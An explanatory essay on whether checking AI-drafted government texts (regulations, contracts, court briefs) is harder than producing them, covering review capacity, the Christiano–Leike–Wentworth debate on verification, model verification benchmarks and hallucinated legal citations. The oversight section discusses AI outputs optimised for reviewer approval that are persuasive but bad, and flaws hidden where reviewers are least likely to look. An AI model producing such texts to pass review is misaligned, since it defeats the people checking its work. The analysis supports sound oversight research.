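# Whether Checking an Action Is Harder Than Taking It in AI-Assisted Governance

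## What it means to take an action and to check it

Governments act largely by issuing texts. A statute, regulation, signed contract or court order changes what people owe and what they may do because a person or body with the right authority adopted its words. A valid US federal regulation binds people and courts "to the same extent as a congressional statute", according to a 1987 appeals court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Arrests, inspections and military strikes are also government actions, but a warrant, rule or order usually authorizes them.

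Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft such texts in minutes, and officials have begun to let them. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The council member behind it did not disclose ChatGPT's role before the vote, according to *AI-Generated Law* (2025), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with AI. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) links that plan to the administration's desire to rewrite many rules while cutting the staff who would write them.

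Once a text is drafted, someone still has to establish whether it is lawful, what effects it will have, and whether it contains a term that its drafter hoped readers would overlook. Researchers who study AI oversight call producing the text *generation* and establishing whether it has a stated property *verification*, or checking. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference in difficulty or cost between producing an output of a given quality and judging whether an output has that quality. Each check covers only a particular property, so a clerk can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists without knowing whether the argument that relies on it is sound.

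### Who drafts and who checks

Congress has agency staff write federal regulations largely because they have technical expertise that legislators lack, but the same expertise makes their work hard for outsiders to check. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls this the "capability-accountability trap" and traces it to the railroad commissions of the nineteenth century.

Most binding regulations go through notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency drafts a proposal. If the proposal is "significant", the agency first sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that compares it with the president's policies, examines the cost-benefit analysis where there is one, and consults other agencies. OIRA ordinarily has 90 days, which can be extended once by 30, according to the law firm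 Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation* (2025). Regulatory agencies that were historically independent must now submit their drafts too, under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), a memo from OIRA's parent office. The agency then publishes the proposal, typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, answers the significant comments and sends the final version back to OIRA. After that review, the agency publishes the rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. People whom the rule harms can usually sue. A court may strike the rule down because the agency exceeded its powers, violated the Constitution, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily and capriciously, meaning that it failed to consider relevant matters or give adequate reasons. Congress can also overturn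 the rule by joint resolution.

This can take a long time. Caputo recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency recently needed three years to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation, which the statute says should be concise, ran to 200 pages.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue for *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that "a lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns." Senior staff vet the interns' drafts, and then the members do. Many legislatures also employ legislative counsel, lawyers who put bills into proper statutory form. Lobbyists supply text as well. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that a lobbyist could hand an AI-drafted amendment straight to a committee chair and it could pass without any lawyer having read it, though she knew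 of no case where this had happened.

Government contracts get much less outside scrutiny. A contracting officer negotiates and signs for the agency, often with help from its lawyers, and the company has its own lawyers. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from notice and comment, and outsiders mostly get involved late. A losing bidder can protest the award, and auditors or an inspector general may review the contract after payments have begun.

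Court briefs are written by lawyers or by pro se litigants, who appear in court without a lawyer. The opposing party has the strongest motive to find faults in a brief. For the court, law clerks do much of the checking. They assist judges by "reviewing submitted filings and verifying legal arguments" (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026), and their role may grow as AI-written filings multiply. A brief has no legal force of its own, but an error in it does damage if everyone misses it and it ends up in a judge's decision. Even an error that is caught does some damage, because someone had to spend time finding it.

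### Four claims about checking

Predictions that AI will overwhelm oversight tend to mix up four claims:

- Checking one document costs more than drafting it.
- AI cuts the cost of drafting by more than it cuts the cost of checking.
- The total volume of text exceeds *review capacity*, the amount of text that a checking body can examine properly in a given time.
- Checkers lack the access, the time or the authority to act on what they find.

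Some invented figures show that whether checking takes longer than drafting is a separate question from whether reviewers can keep up. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to draft and 100 to check, and that the drafters have 50,000 hours a year and the reviewers 5,000. The drafters can produce 50 rules a year, and the reviewers can check them all. Now suppose AI cuts drafting to 10 hours and checking to 50. The reviewers can check twice as many rules as before, but checking a rule now takes five times as long as drafting it, rather than a tenth as long. If the drafters use all their hours, they produce 5,000 rules, and the reviewers can check only 100 of them. If the drafters produce only 80 rules, the reviewers can check them all with time to spare.

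How hard a check is depends on what the checker wants to know. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes legal services as "credence goods", whose quality is hard to judge even with hindsight. Other lawyers often cannot tell whether a client won because of the lawyer's skill or in spite of it. Judges have a similar difficulty with science. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, the 1984 pollution case that led courts to defer to agencies for the next forty years, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In Caputo's history, courts mostly checked whether the agency had kept a record, followed the steps and given plausible reasons, rather than whether its answer was correct. That kind of check takes little work compared with three years of rulemaking, but establishing that the new air quality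 number is the right one might take as much work as choosing it did.

Whether taking an action or checking it was harder to begin with doesn't determine which one AI will speed up more. Curl and colleagues expect human speed to set the limit. Even if AI could instantly draft fifty perfect contract provisions, the party signing them would need time to work out how they affected its interests. *The New Pro Se* (2026), on AI and self-representation in US federal courts, adds institutional reasons for delay. A litigant can start using a chatbot right away, while a court has to deal with procurement requirements, ethics standards and doubts about reliability. The paper describes a "capacity mismatch" that would arise if litigants' drafting capacity grew faster than the courts' capacity to screen what they file.

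Institutions can receive more text than they can handle even without AI. US debt collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and Curl and colleagues describe state courts that responded by delegating cases to assistants or running "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence. AI removes a limit that many institutions depended on without knowing it. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, opens with the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. Schneier and Sanders argue that the magazine, like newspapers, legislators' offices and courts, had relied on "the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume".

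A checker can also be quick and correct without changing anything. A member of the public may point out a flaw in a proposed rule, and the agency may answer the comment and keep the flaw. Reviewers can also lose time for reasons unrelated to drafting speed. In October 2025 the White House cut OIRA's review of most deregulatory actions to 28 days, according to Morgan Lewis. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) raises a similar concern about courts. A judge can order the government to stop an unlawful action that is still under way. Once the action is complete, the people it injured have to seek a remedy, which is harder to get from the federal government than from most defendants and may not repair the harm. Better software for finding errors would be of little use to them, or to an inspector general who cannot obtain the relevant document.

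### The argument that checkers lose ground

The claims about speed, volume and authority feed into a larger argument about power. In steps:

1. AI makes official texts cheap to produce.
2. Checking those texts does not become cheap at the same rate.
3. Texts that nobody has properly checked take effect anyway.
4. So the institutions that check lose ground to the institutions that act.

Several authors have argued for parts of this argument, and O'Keefe and colleagues come closest to making all of it. They hypothesize that advances in AI are "likely to empower the executive branch at the expense of the coordinate branches", meaning Congress and the courts, unless policy counteracts this. One of their reasons is that AI lets the executive act at "a superhuman pace and scale". But much of their case is about surveillance, emergency powers, and AI agents that would obey orders a human official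 might refuse or leak, so a reader could reject premise 2 and still accept their conclusion.

Kolt (2026) suggests in *Superintelligence and Law* that if AI systems wrote law at superhuman speed, new rules might come too fast for "other actors, especially humans," to know what the law is at a given time. Schneier and Sanders describe a similar problem in institutions that already receive AI-written text, where "the humans on the receiving end can't keep up."

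Premise 1 is the easiest to grant. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) already describes AI, with caveats, as "a semi-autonomous drafter of briefs, contracts, and even laws". But easier drafting matters only where drafting was causing the delay, and *AI-Generated Law* includes this objection: "Drafting is rarely the bottleneck in passing new law." Legislators spend most of their time amending, trading and reaching agreement, which a faster first draft doesn't change. The objection is strong for statutes, weaker for regulations, which an agency can issue without a majority vote, and weaker still for lawsuits, which a single person can file.

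Caputo disputes premise 2. He thinks general-purpose AI could let courts, Congress and the public query large administrative records "at much lower marginal cost", so that the cost of verifying what agencies do grows more slowly than the complexity of what they do. He says institutions would have to build this capacity, and he acknowledges that politics may prevent it. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for the same possibility when they ask which AI tools for judges could close the gap with the executive.

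Premise 3 depends heavily on the kind of text. A bill has no effect until legislators vote for it, and a brief has none until a judge agrees with it, so both require a human decision first, though the people deciding may not check the draft closely, as in Porto Alegre. A final regulation takes effect on its date unless somebody stops it. On Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, writers from Governing for Impact consider an agency that uses AI to justify a rule and rebut the public's comments, "subject to only the most cursory human review and rubber-stamping". They expect such rules to be vulnerable in court, partly because the law can plausibly be read as requiring real human involvement in the reasoning. If judges agree, carelessly checked rules would not stay in effect for long, provided someone challenges them in court.

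The conclusion can also be read in two ways, as a claim about the number of rules checked or about the share checked. In the invented example above, the review office checks twice as many rules as before, but the share it checks falls from 100% to 2%. Whether this counts as weaker oversight depends on what is in the unchecked 98%.

### Checking involves drafting

In the argument, the people who act and the people who check are separate camps with separate work. In practice, much of checking is writing. A group that wants a court to strike down a regulation has to draft a complaint, then briefs, and often a motion asking the judge to block the rule in the meantime. Public comments, judicial opinions and the resolutions Congress uses to overturn rules also have to be written. When AI makes drafting easier, it therefore helps the checkers too, which counts against premise 2. It helps most where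 the writing was the obstacle, as for a small business with a sound objection to a rule and no lawyer to put it into words.

But each of these checks is itself a text that someone else has to check. The agency has to go through the comments, and the judge has to read the complaint. Calo fears that large numbers of AI comments, which nobody needs to vet before sending, would make it hard to find the ones from people whom a rule really affects. Schneier and Sanders point out that the same tool that lets a citizen describe a real experience to a legislator also lets a lobbyist pass off many letters as the views of many individuals.

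The people who draft for the government also check it. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says that the executive branch "is checked in significant part by its human workforce". An official who has to write an unlawful rule can object, stall or tell a reporter. Writing may act as a check even on a willing drafter. Another post on Notice & Comment suggests that "the act of writing out a defense can create cognitive dissonance", sometimes enough to change the writer's mind, and that an agency may lose this check if AI writes even the first draft. How much it would lose is uncertain, since some scholars think that agencies are already so attached to their proposals by the time the public sees them that human drafters seldom reconsider either.

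## Whether verifying is easier than producing in general

Before government agencies began using chatbots to draft documents, AI oversight researchers were debating whether people could hand technical research to AI systems and then judge the results. Much of the debate was about a comparison with computer science, where checking an answer is often far easier than finding it.

### A puzzle that is easy to check

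Suppose an agency can choose among six projects, which cost 15, 22, 31, 47, 58 and 64 million dollars, and it has to spend exactly 100 million. Finding a selection that works takes some trial and error, but checking a proposed selection of 22, 31 and 47 takes only two additions. With six projects there are only 64 possible selections, so a patient person could try them all. With sixty there are more than a billion billion, yet checking a proposed selection still takes fewer than 60 additions.

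Computer scientists classify such questions by how fast the work grows as the puzzle gets bigger. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in "polynomial time", which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes in polynomial time. In the budget puzzle, the question is whether any selection costs exactly 100 million, and a selection that does is the proof. Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer that can answer a question in polynomial time can confirm a yes without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, and that no method solves every puzzle of this kind in polynomial time.

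Language models can also be better at checking answers than at producing them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes models that learned to recognize valid cycles accurately but could not produce them.

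### Why oversight researchers expected checking to be easier

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, built a plan on the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) proposed that AI systems do most of the research on making AI act as people intend, while people concentrate on evaluating that research. He cited P and NP, but took most of his evidence from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can judge their staff in a fraction of the hours the staff work.

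His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12 hours across four reviewers, yet two committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure slightly overstates how well the reviewers judged the papers. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree because they missed the same mistake. Still, the reviews provided real information in about 1% of the time it took to write the papers.

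Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify important plans proposed by AI. When a reader asked for examples, Christiano offered computer science papers, software, computer chips and physics theories. Checking what the data from a particle collider show takes physicists far less effort than designing and building the collider.

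Leike himself listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Nutritional supplements are often of poor quality because buyers can't test them without a laboratory. He also thought checking might not be easier when the checker can't try the thing out. If a program might do damage when it runs, a reviewer has to find any hidden flaw by reading the code, and rewriting the program from scratch could be less work. Reviewers of a regulation are usually in a similar position, since they have to judge it before anyone has lived under it.

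### Halting programs and piles of sand

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that P and NP offer less support than they seem to for the claim that verifying is generally easier than producing. NP contains, by definition, only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some answers are easy to check but hard to find, but this would not show whether a research plan or a law is easy to check.

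He gave an example in which verifying is harder than producing. A program halts if it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one that halts, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied with the example of a pile of sand. Asked for a pile more than six inches tall, he could make one of twelve inches. If somebody brought him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments, and perhaps answers to philosophical questions about what "tall" means, to decide whether it passed, but he could ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a halting program and receives one that halts only if arithmetic contains a contradiction can send it back. A checker who may reject whatever is too hard to check needs only to recognize some good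 answers and accept no bad ones, which is much less demanding than sorting every possible answer correctly.

How much this helps in government depends on who can send work back. A legislator can vote against a bill that nobody can explain, and a contracting officer can decline to sign. But a judge has to decide a case even if the briefs are hard to follow, and a business has to comply with a rule even if its lawyers don't understand it. Rejecting whatever is hard to understand would also block some worthwhile rules that are complicated.

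Wentworth answered that the dangerous cases don't look borderline, because someone who wants to deceive a reviewer will look for a program or contract that seems clear but isn't. The reviewer then sees no reason to send it back.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) extends the argument beyond programs. Wentworth wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. In the discussion that followed, he said he could not write a test that only the best refrigerator for him would pass, because he does not understand his own long-term values well enough. The distinction between P and NP doesn't help here, because it applies only to exactly stated problems.

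One could reply that designing a refrigerator would be even harder. Christiano claimed that checking is easier than producing, and this can be true when both are hard. That reply fairly defends what he wrote, but it does little to help a review office that receives more rules than it can check.

One of Wentworth's commenters added a reason why checking can be harder than producing even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. A person who produces something can stay within the part of the subject they understand well, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. For example, a lawyer who drafts a contract can stick to clauses whose meaning courts settled long ago, but the lawyer on the other side has to review whichever clauses the drafter chose.

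### One flaw and no flaws

In the budget puzzle, one example is enough to show that some selection costs exactly 100 million. No selection costs exactly 90 million, but proving that requires checking all 64 selections or finding an argument that covers them all.

Claims about legal texts also differ in how easy they are to check. If a critic says that a rule cites a nonexistent case, a reader can look up the citation. Confirming a reviewer's claim that the rule conflicts with no statute requires checking every provision of the rule against every statute that might apply.

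Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and Christiano concerns this distinction. Wentworth argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano attributed the difficulty to an imbalance of effort: an attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness, while a defender has to search everywhere. But he said that a claim to have found a weakness is usually easy to check, because the person making it can demonstrate the attack. He had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking programs with a deliberate hidden fault, and thought that laypeople could recognize the faults quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that flaws too subtle to recognize would also be missing from anyone's collection of examples. Christiano thought researchers could still test the point by looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred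 hours to confirm, but neither persuaded the other.

If Christiano is right, people can use AI to search for flaws and confirm each one themselves. Some proposals for having AI systems argue against each other build on this idea. But confirming and fixing the flaws that are found does not establish that none are left. If the search stops finding flaws, the reassurance this gives depends on how good the search was.

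Finding one flaw in a draft is much easier than finding them all. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing each flaw, independently of the others. If a draft has 20 flaws, the reviewer is practically certain to find at least one but has only a 12% chance of finding them all. If a single flaw is enough to send a draft back, even a hurried review works well against sloppy work. It works much less well against a careful draft with one flaw, particularly if the drafter put it where the reviewer was least likely to look.

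Sometimes a checker can avoid the search by accepting only texts of a simple form. A program with no loops and no way to call itself will halt, so Turing's result doesn't apply to a checker who accepts only such programs. Many websites let users format their comments only with a few simple codes, because it is hard to confirm that arbitrary web code is harmless. The closest equivalent in regulation may be an amendment that changes one number. A reader can see at once that nothing else has changed, though not whether the new number is right.

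### Any text, a convincing text and a good text

Whether producing is easier than checking also depends on what counts as having produced something. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can say "Eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether the diet would benefit the general population would take years. Wei also points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

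In both cases the comparison is between producing *anything* and checking whether it is *good*. Producing a diet that is known to work is at least as hard as testing one, because the test is part of the job. Suppose a draft takes *d* hours to write and *c* hours to check, and that a fraction *p* of drafts turn out to be good. Someone who writes and checks drafts until one passes will spend, on average,

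(*d* + *c*) / *p* hours.

That is always more than *c*, the effort of checking one draft. A drafter may write a good text without checking it, but nobody knows it is good until someone checks.

The formula also shows when AI saves time and when it doesn't. If a person takes 100 hours to write a draft, checking takes 10, and half the drafts are good, a good rule takes an average of 220 hours. If AI cuts the writing to six minutes and the drafts are as good as before, the average drops to about 20 hours, nearly all of it checking. It rises to 101 hours if only one AI draft in ten is good, and to about 250 if only one in 25 is, which is longer than without AI. In practice reviewers repair bad drafts instead of throwing them away, so bad drafts would add less time than this. But once drafting takes almost no time, the time needed to get a good text depends almost entirely on how often the drafts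 are good and how long they take to check.

A text can also look good to its reviewer without being good. Wentworth expected only a tiny fraction of all the ten-page documents a reviewer would approve to be good, since being good is a demanding extra condition. An AI system that searched only for approval would therefore almost always find a document that was persuasive but bad. Christiano replied that the same argument would imply that nearly all persuasive work by humans is bad, which it is not. He thought that fooling a short review is easier than doing good work, but that doing good work soon becomes the easier way to pass as reviews get longer and involve informed critics. Leike partly agreed with Wentworth. He thought it unlikely that people on their own could reject every bad research proposal, and had more hope for people who use AI to help evaluate them.

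If Christiano is right, the length of a review matters a great deal for government texts. Shortening a review lets through a few extra mistakes, and it can also make the review reward texts that look good instead of texts that are well drafted.

### How checkable a regulation is

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. They interested him because AI developers train models by rewarding the successes among many attempts at a task, which requires a quick way to recognize success. How well a regulation meets the five conditions depends heavily on which of its properties one checks.

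| Wei's condition | Do the sources that the rule cites exist? | Is the rule a good one? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good answer is | Yes | No. People disagree about what the rule should achieve and who should pay for it |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, for each source in a searchable database | No. Review takes weeks or months, and the effects can take years to appear |
| One can check many answers at once | Yes | Hardly. Each rule needs people who know the subject |
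| The result of the check closely tracks quality | Yes, for this property | Weakly. A bad rule can survive review, and a court can strike down a good one over procedure |
| One can easily rank many answers | Yes, by the share of sources that exist | Partly. Cost-benefit analysis gives a figure for each option, but the figure depends on disputed assumptions |

Whether a rule is lawful falls between the two columns. Courts give an authoritative answer, but they take a long time and judges often disagree.

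Wei concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, AI drafts should improve fastest in things anyone can check quickly, such as citations, formatting and cross-references. That would be welcome, but reviewers sometimes treat careless mistakes as a sign that the rest needs a closer look, and they wouldn't see that sign in a draft with perfect citations and a badly chosen policy.

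Preparation can make checking easier. A math teacher with an answer key can mark a paper in seconds, and programmers write tests that any later version of the program must pass. In Wei's terms, someone does research on the task beforehand so that each later check takes little effort. This helps when many texts have to meet the same requirements, as when an office processes thousands of similar permits, but it helps much less when a rule is the first of its kind.

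### What tests of language models have found

Researchers have measured the gap in language models, mostly on mathematics, computer code and simple facts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it as how much more often the final answer is right when a verifier picks from several of a model's answers than when the model answers once. Even a crude verifier can produce a positive gap. On three test datasets, the most common of 32 answers was right more often than a single answer was on average.

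Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured the gap between producing and verifying facts. They asked GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When they proposed a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. So if two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, a model asked about both answers will accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

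The same researchers also taught smaller models invented facts and then trained them on updated versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check a statement, they often accepted both the new answer and the old one. Texts that report a change seldom add that the earlier version is now false, and Davidson and colleagues think this is why the old answer survives. Because legislatures often amend statutes, a model that can state the current law correctly might still approve a draft that relies on the old version, although giving it the current text should help. The experiments did not test this.

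Checking long arguments is harder than checking facts. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models solve recent competition problems in mathematics, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in the models' solutions. Other models then marked the same steps. The score averaged the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps rejected, so a model that approved everything would get 50%. GPT-5 scored 87%, while several weaker models scored under 60% because they approved nearly every step. Claude Sonnet 4 fell in between. It was much better at judging solutions than at writing them, scoring 78% at judging whole solutions although only 4 of the 72 it wrote were fully correct.

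Models that are better at producing answers are also better at checking them, but only up to a point, according to *Variation in Verification* (2025). On problems of medium difficulty, the models that solved more problems were consistently better checkers. On hard problems, a model that could solve about 60% checked no better than one that could solve about 40%. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to solve math problems and then tested them on checking another model's solutions. Checking accuracy barely changed for the smallest model, fell by nearly 5 points for the middle one, and rose by more than 4 for the largest. Training the same models to check instead raised accuracy by 17, 6 and 5 points, respectively. The largest model gained about as much from either kind of training, but the results for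 the other two suggest that better drafting tools won't necessarily become better checking tools without separate work.

All these tests gave the model something to judge, but checking a regulation often requires a list of things to look for, and writing a complete list is a different skill. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged one word at a time or wrote out every word that fit. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong entries and missing ones, a family of open models scored 0.60 to 0.77 at judging and 0.26 to 0.48 at listing. Bigger models did better at both, but the gap remained. These models answered without reasoning first. Allowing a newer model to reason step by step nearly closed the gap on this exercise, though reasoning helped less reliably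 when the task was writing tests for computer programs.

The researchers then planted mistakes in finished lists and asked models to review them. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can question a wrong entry because it is on the page, but finding a missing one means redoing part of the original work. An agency that had AI write its review checklist could face the same problem, since an item missing from the checklist might go unnoticed in every rule the agency reviewed with it.

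The evidence is thinnest for work that has no answer key, which includes most policy judgments. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reported that his team at Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where evaluation is unreliable, and had not made much progress. He was more optimistic about alignment overall than in 2022, partly because researchers could still read and understand what the models produced. He expected that many current methods would no longer work the same way once researchers lost that ability.

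### Seventeen million lines

Pandit and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution would be hard to verify, because someone would have to check every step of a long proof. Thirteen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI newsletter, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that the community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

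This was possible because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The computer only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by permitted rules, which it can do for millions of lines without any insight into why the proof works. People still have to check that the software is sound and that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short, and mathematicians agree on what it means.

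The proof also avoids the problem of showing that no flaw exists. If the software is sound and accepts the proof, every step is valid, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust Claude. But whoever produces the proof has to spell out every step in a form that the computer accepts, which is much more work than writing for a human reader.

Most official texts lack an exact statement of what they must achieve, which a computer would need to prove them correct. Wentworth notes that even for software, writing down precisely what one wants can take as much work as writing the program. For a regulation, the people who would have to write it down may also disagree about what they want. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". A computer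 can check that a standard uses the same number throughout its 200 pages of explanation. It can't prove that the number is requisite until someone has defined "requisite", and people who want a different number will dispute the definition.

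## Checking whether a text is lawful

Lawyers break the question of whether a regulation is lawful into narrower ones, because no proof checker such as Lean can settle it. Suppose a draft rule charges trucking firms an inspection fee and cites a 1998 appeals court decision as authority for it. A reviewer would want to know whether the decision exists, whether it says that agencies may charge such fees, whether the Supreme Court has since ruled otherwise, whether the fee conflicts with another statute, and whether a judge would uphold the fee.

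| Question | What the reviewer has to read | When the reviewer is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited sources exist? | An index of cases and statutes | After looking up every citation |
| Do they say what the text claims? | The cited sources | After reading every cited passage in context |
| Is a controlling authority missing? | Sources that the text does not cite | At no definite point |
| Does the text fit the rest of the law? | Any law that might interact with it | At no definite point |
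| Would a court agree? | All of the above, and how judges have reasoned in similar cases | When a court rules |

A controlling authority is a statute or decision that the court has to follow. The work in the first two rows grows with the length of the draft, while the work in the next two grows with the size of the body of law, which is far larger than the draft.

### Whether the cited sources exist

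Invented citations became notorious through *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury lawsuit against an airline in New York. The passenger's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such errors. When the airline and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

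The database held 979 cases on March 1, 2026 (Haber, *The Invisible Ripple Effect*), and 2,334 by November 23 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). A separate British count reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

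New cases are arriving more slowly. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth, a pace of about 200 a quarter. Damien Charlotin, the researcher who runs the database, attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models and tools. He told her, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Counts for recent quarters may still rise, since courts can take months to rule on a bad filing. The database also omits invented citations that no court noticed.

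The decline is recent, as *Who Checks the Citations?* still found the number of such filings growing from year to year in June 2026. The paper also tested eight generations of ChatGPT by having each write the same 92 legal documents. About 1% of the citations were false in the best version from mid-2024, compared with nearly 7% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a reviewer had more to look up even where the error rate was low.

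Software can do most of the work of looking up citations. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database, according to Hicks. But the tests in *Who Checks the Citations?* included 132 genuine citations that this database lacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5, which looked for other evidence first, flagged 25%. Commercial databases are more complete but can cost up to $100 a query. In Canada, which has a free national database of judgments, a tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search", but this check is harder for many Americans without lawyers.

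### Whether the sources say what the text claims

In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer who signed the brief had used an AI tool to help write it and had left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The next day he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the errors. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics, and the lawyer who signed the brief chaired its AI subcommittee.

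Judges have missed similar errors. In July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion cited cases for points they did not support, misstated how some had ended, and attributed to the defendants statements that nobody had accused them of making. The judge acted within 24 hours of receiving a letter from lawyers in the case, according to *When AI Writes the Law* (MacKenzie, 2026). A federal court in Mississippi withdrew a ruling the same week.

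If nobody had noticed the errors in the CorMedix opinion, other lawyers could have cited its false statements as law. Anyone who checked those citations would have found a real opinion that said what the lawyers claimed. Haber warns that AI errors gain legitimacy in this way each time someone reuses them. One of Haber's examples is a White House health report from May 2025 that contained fabricated sources, which officials first dismissed as "formatting issues".

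AI models are fairly good at judging whether a source supports a claim, provided they are given the right source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and one-line claims about them. The models had to decide whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best model was right 97% of the time, though it was also used to build the test, which may have raised its score. Across all seven, the models accepted as supported only 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15.4% of those it did not address.

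Some of the wrong answers were excusable. One decision identified a traffic offense only by its section number, and the claim described the offense as leaving the scene of an injury accident. The description was accurate, but the decision did not include it, and at least six of the seven models counted the claim as supported. Confusing a majority ruling with a dissent would matter more in court, because a dissent is not binding law. When a claim attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse, the models on average got 14% of the answers wrong.

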